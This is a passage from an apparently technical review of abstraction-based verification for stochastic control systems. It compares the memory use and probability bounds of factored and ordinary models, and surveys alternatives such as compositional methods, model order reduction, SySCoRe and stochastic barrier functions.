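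That experiment used a robot moving in a plane, with 810,000 cells and nine inputs. The factored model took 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The ordinary one took 80.2 and ran out of memory on the 18-gigabyte test computer. Both models were sparse, so the ratio between their sizes is much smaller than the factor of 6,750 for dense storage. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, the factored model gave a lower bound of 0.50 on the probability of reaching the goal from the starting state. With 25,000 samples, the bound rose to 0.87. Both bounds hold with at least 95% confidence.

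Even 1,000 samples for each of 7.3 million combinations of cell and action would amount to 7.3 billion transitions. At the model's one second per step, a single robot would need about 230 years to record them, so in practice the data would have to come from a simulator.

On a three-variable unicycle, the guaranteed probability at 1,000 samples was 0.268 for the factored model and 0.001 for the ordinary one. At 25,000 samples the probabilities were 0.922 and 0.861, so factoring helped most when data were scarce. None of the five test systems contained a neural network. For a known network, CROWN can bound the output over each cell directly from the weights, without samples.

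### Other routes to higher dimension

In many systems, each variable's next value depends on only some of the present values, but the models above do not use this structure. In the six-variable linear system, each next value depends on only two present values. A model that stored, for each variable, one row of intervals per combination of those two values would need 6,144 numbers instead of 25 million. Earlier work used dynamic Bayesian networks, which record such dependencies as a graph, to build finite models of continuous systems. Nazeri and colleagues leave this extension of their method to future work.

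A neural controller limits this saving, because every coordinate that the control affects directly then depends on everything the network observes. A position that changes only with velocity still depends on just a few coordinates. If a single network models the whole plant, its bounds generally make every coordinate depend on all the others. Even when the transitions are represented very compactly, the analysis must still compute and store a value for each of the Nⁿ cells.

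Compositional methods avoid the joint table by building a separate model for each subsystem and combining the guarantees. They require limits on how strongly the subsystems influence one another, and the combination rule restricts which specifications they can handle. Model order reduction replaces the system with one that has fewer variables before laying the grid, and adjusts the guarantee for the difference between the two systems. Mathiesen and colleagues regard model order reduction as complementary to their method.

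SySCoRe, a tool that combines such reductions with ordinary Markov decision processes, stores much less per cell. On the car-parking task over 100 steps, it reached an average gap of 0.006 with 360,000 cells and 115 megabytes. The product form reached a gap of 0.007 with only 22,500 cells, but used 938 megabytes. Mathiesen and colleagues expect their model to scale better because it needs fewer cells per axis, but they could not test this against SySCoRe because it supports grids only in two dimensions.

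The set-valued models of Gracia and Lahijanian can still be used when noise is dependent across axes, since they do not require a product form, but they do not remove the exponential growth with the number of state variables.

Stochastic barrier functions need no finite model. Such a function is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. If its expected value rises by at most c per step from every safe state, the probability of leaving the safe set within k steps is at most the function's starting value plus ck. Mathiesen and colleagues, as well as Gracia and Lahijanian, describe the resulting bounds as more conservative than those from abstractions, but a barrier function can still give a useful guarantee for a system with too many variables for any grid.
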